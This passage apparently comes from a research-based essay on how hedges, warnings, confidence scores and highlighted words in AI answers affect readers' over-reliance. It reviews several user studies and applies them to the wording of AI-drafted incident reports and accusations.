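In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people in the United States answer eight yes-or-no medical questions with access to the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. The comparison group saw no AI answers.

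One of these groups saw only answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answers | 67.0% | 11.5% | 63.9% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 59.9% | 11.3% | 67.9% |
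| Some first-person hedges | 52.2% | 9.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | (35.3%) | (22.1%) | 74.2% |

The figures in brackets show how often people without the AI gave the same wrong answers as the AI, or missed the answers it got right. So about half of the apparent over-reliance on unhedged answers might have happened without the AI. The hedges reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance overall, but the group without the AI still did best, which isn't surprising when half of the AI's answers are wrong.

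Only first-person hedges raised overall accuracy significantly, but the difference between them and impersonal hedges was not significant. Incident reports rarely contain an "I", and wordings such as "may have" and "the record does not show" are impersonal, so the evidence that they help is weaker. Impersonal hedges may have another advantage, because their readers more often attributed the uncertainty to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5%, compared with 41.3% for first-person hedges), which is usually the right explanation in a report based on logs.

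The hedges appeared at random, on right and wrong answers alike. This makes it possible to estimate how accurate a hedge has to be before it does more good than harm. Within the impersonal group, a hedge raised readers' accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. If w is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, hedging helps on average when:

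15.2 × w > 11.7 × (1 − w), which means w > 0.43

For first-person hedges, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.3. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions and weight both kinds of mistake equally. But they suggest that hedges can mislead more readers than they help if most hedged claims are right.

### What readers think the model knows

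In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models.

The measure was again AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, so they missed much of the information about the models' errors that the probabilities contained.

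In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers' confidence in an answer rose as its opening changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at spotting errors. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and its hedge.

Some readers may therefore trust the rewritten outage report more just because it is longer than the original. A fair test would compare it with an unmarked report of the same length.

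To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. Readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers were no more accurate. They usually agreed with the model, and when they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

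Readers who are warned that an answer is doubtful still need a way to find the right one. Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, which may be why hedges improved their answers. The two studies differ in other ways too, but it seems sensible to put a link to the relevant log or document beside each uncertainty mark.

An AI's certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence on a seven-point scale was about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct.

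### Hedges in other languages

Most of these experiments used English, as did the earlier ones by Zhou and colleagues. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual people trivia questions in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants per language pair. Participants saw the start of a model's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

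Participants who read both Japanese and English answers relied on hedged ones more often in Japanese. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so a reader may take one for ordinary politeness. Reliance on hedged answers in French and German didn't differ significantly from English.

Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often a reader would accept a wrong answer that contained a booster:

risk = share of answers with boosters that are wrong × share of such answers that readers rely on

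For GPT-4o in English, this was 11.26% × 66.34%, or about 7.5%. In Japanese it was 14.85% × 78.91%, or about 11.7%. The formula assumes that readers are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That is plausible for obscure trivia but less so for events readers know about.

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but readers discounted the hedges. A literal translation of "may have caused" may therefore not make readers equally cautious, so an organisation that translates its house style should test the translation with people who read reports in that language.

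### General notices

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases. They then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one.

The title is a little too strong. The students rarely took the advice even without a warning, so there was little reliance to reduce. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, which includes a substantial effect in either direction. Since both diagnoses were plausible, the trial also couldn't show whether the warning improved the students' decisions.

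*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a different notice, with better results. About 400 people answered difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. The researchers chose the advice so that half of it was wrong. They compared ordinary advice with three alternatives: a reminder to verify the information, red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and an argument without a stated answer.

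| Version of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed bad advice as often as good advice. Only the reminder improved the ratio significantly, and it did not do so in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. Each participant answered only two questions of each type, and with so many comparisons, one result at p = 0.04 could be chance. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time.

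In their review of experiments, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. More specific information looks more promising. In one study they cover, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect errors in three domains.

A notice that AI can make mistakes may do little because people already know this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% of whom thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings but were more positive about guidance to check results.

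About three-quarters of those asked said they check AI output at least some of the time, but they may overstate how often they do. Kim and colleagues' participants said they had used the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of their answers, yet they clicked a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source. A test of a notice should therefore record what readers do as well as what they say, particularly since the Munich court gave little weight to users' ability to check the links.

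Some people may even trust a text more because it carries a notice. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), one participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The study had only 52 participants and found no significant effect of the disclaimer's position, so it doesn't support its subtitle's claim that disclaimers create overconfidence.

### Scores, steps and single words

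Uncertainty can also appear as a score for the whole answer or as marks on parts of it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these formats in a study of 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with a model's help. One group saw answers with no uncertainty shown. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

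- The score for the whole answer made people slightly less confident in their own answers but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the model.
- With scores for each step, people clicked on a source for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without any scores. They also searched the web less.
- With highlighted words, people agreed with the model more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4%. Agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones.

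None of the formats improved accuracy. The fall in checking is a concern for any rule that marks individual claims, because readers may rely on the marks instead of checking the source. The scores also came from the model, which was often overconfident when wrong. Marks based on a comparison with a record might work better, but this experiment didn't test them.

The increase in agreement with highlighted words conflicts with Bo and colleagues' finding that highlighting made people follow less advice. Their participants had already given their own answers, which may have made them more willing to reject the model's. Both studies based the highlighting on token probabilities, which reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts.

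*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that confidence percentages have helped people work with some older AI systems, but that the effects of different confidence indicators on chatbot users are still unclear. For now, there is no strong reason to replace a sentence such as "The record does not rule out other causes" with a percentage.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence. Its 210 participants read messages from a worker who had followed instructions to place puzzle pieces, and rated how likely each placement was to be correct on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 36% of the placements were correct. The last column of the table below shows how much higher participants rated correct placements than wrong ones.

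| Messages | How confident they seemed | Difference between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| More detailed | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| "Self-hedged" | 56.6 | 8.8 |

The last two kinds of messages seemed about equally uncertain, but one helped readers much more than the other, so the amount of hedging alone can't explain the benefit. More detail also helped without making the messages seem less confident, which supports giving the reason for a doubt as well as a hedge. The "self-hedged" result is exploratory and comes from only 42 people.

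### Testing accusations

These experiments test whether readers judge an answer or action correctly. When the text accuses someone, researchers also need to test how readers judge that person, because readers might accept that the evidence is weak and still think less of the accused.

The restaurant fire experiments described earlier show that mentioning who did something can increase blame. Researchers, not language models, wrote those accounts, and neither version expressed doubt. The rewritten outage report still begins with "An engineer deployed a configuration change," which could also increase blame.

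An organisation could test this by giving different groups of readers these versions of the constructed report:

| Version | What it contains about the test |
|---|---|
| No accusation | Nothing |
| Hedged | "The engineer may have skipped the required test." |
| Flat | "The engineer skipped the required test." |
| Corrected | The flat sentence, followed later by "Correction: the record contains nothing about a test." |

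Readers would rate the engineer's blame from 1 to 7 and decide whether the company should discipline the engineer. The share of the harm that remains after hedging is:

remaining harm = (blame when hedged − blame with no accusation) / (blame when flat − blame with no accusation)

If the average ratings were 2.0 without the accusation, 3.5 with the hedged one and 5.0 with the flat one, half of the harm would remain after hedging. Using the corrected rating instead of the hedged one shows how much harm remains after a correction. If a large share remained, that would support the rule that writers must leave out accusations without evidence, even as possibilities. If almost none remained, the case for the rule would be weaker, although such accusations would still be unsupported.

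Half of the readers in each group could see "A configuration change went live at 14:02" in place of the sentence about the engineer, to test the effect of mentioning who acted. The main comparison needs roughly 16/d² readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, which is 64 per group for half a standard deviation and 400 for a fifth. Testing whether the effect of the wording differs between groups would require more readers.

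### Too many marks

One objection to the requirement is that hedging makes a text less useful. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant found the answers "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust. All three of Bo and colleagues' alternatives also made the advice seem less helpful. In the bean task, leaving out the final answer reduced the share of good advice that people followed at all from 91% to 67%.

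Readers might also learn to ignore marks that are often wrong. This is plausible, but the experiments described here don't establish it. Zhou and colleagues' readers recovered well from early hedges on right answers, but the experiment covered only 50 rounds of a game. Someone who reads incident reports every day for a year might react differently.

The best reply to both objections is to mark fewer claims and choose them more carefully. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers of a long answer still have to decide which uncertain parts deserve attention. If half of the claims are marked, the marks give readers little help in deciding.

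Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported. Rule A marks 18 of the unsupported claims and 40 sound ones. Rule B marks 14 of the unsupported claims and 4 sound ones.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsupported claims caught | 18/20 = 90% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Share of marks that are right | 18/58 = 31% | 14/18 = 78% |
| Share of unmarked claims that are unsupported | 2/42 = 5% | 6/82 = 7% |

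Rule A catches four more unsupported claims but wrongly marks 36 more sound ones. If readers treat the marks the same way under both rules, A is better only when missing an unsupported claim does more than nine times (36 divided by 4) as much harm as marking a sound one.

Readers may act on one rule's marks more often than the other's. If they act on every mark under rule B but only 70% of the marks under rule A, they will question all 14 of the unsupported claims marked under B and, on average, 12.6 of the 18 marked under A. Rule A loses its advantage once readers act on its marks less than 78% as often as on B's (14 divided by 18).

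The thresholds from Kim and colleagues' data also favour rule B for finished texts. A hedge helped on average when at least 30% to 43% of the hedged answers were wrong. Rule A's 31% is barely within that range, and some of the unsupported claims it marks will turn out to be true. Rule B's 78% is well above the range, which leaves much more room for such claims.

Rule A is better when someone checks the draft before publication. The reviewer has to look at 58 claims instead of 18, but can remove the 40 false alarms so that readers see only the correct marks. This is worth the extra time for a medical summary or an investigation that could end someone's career. Rule B is better for a routine report that goes straight to busy readers, provided that a person still reads every claim that assigns blame, because one of the six unsupported claims the rule misses could be an accusation.
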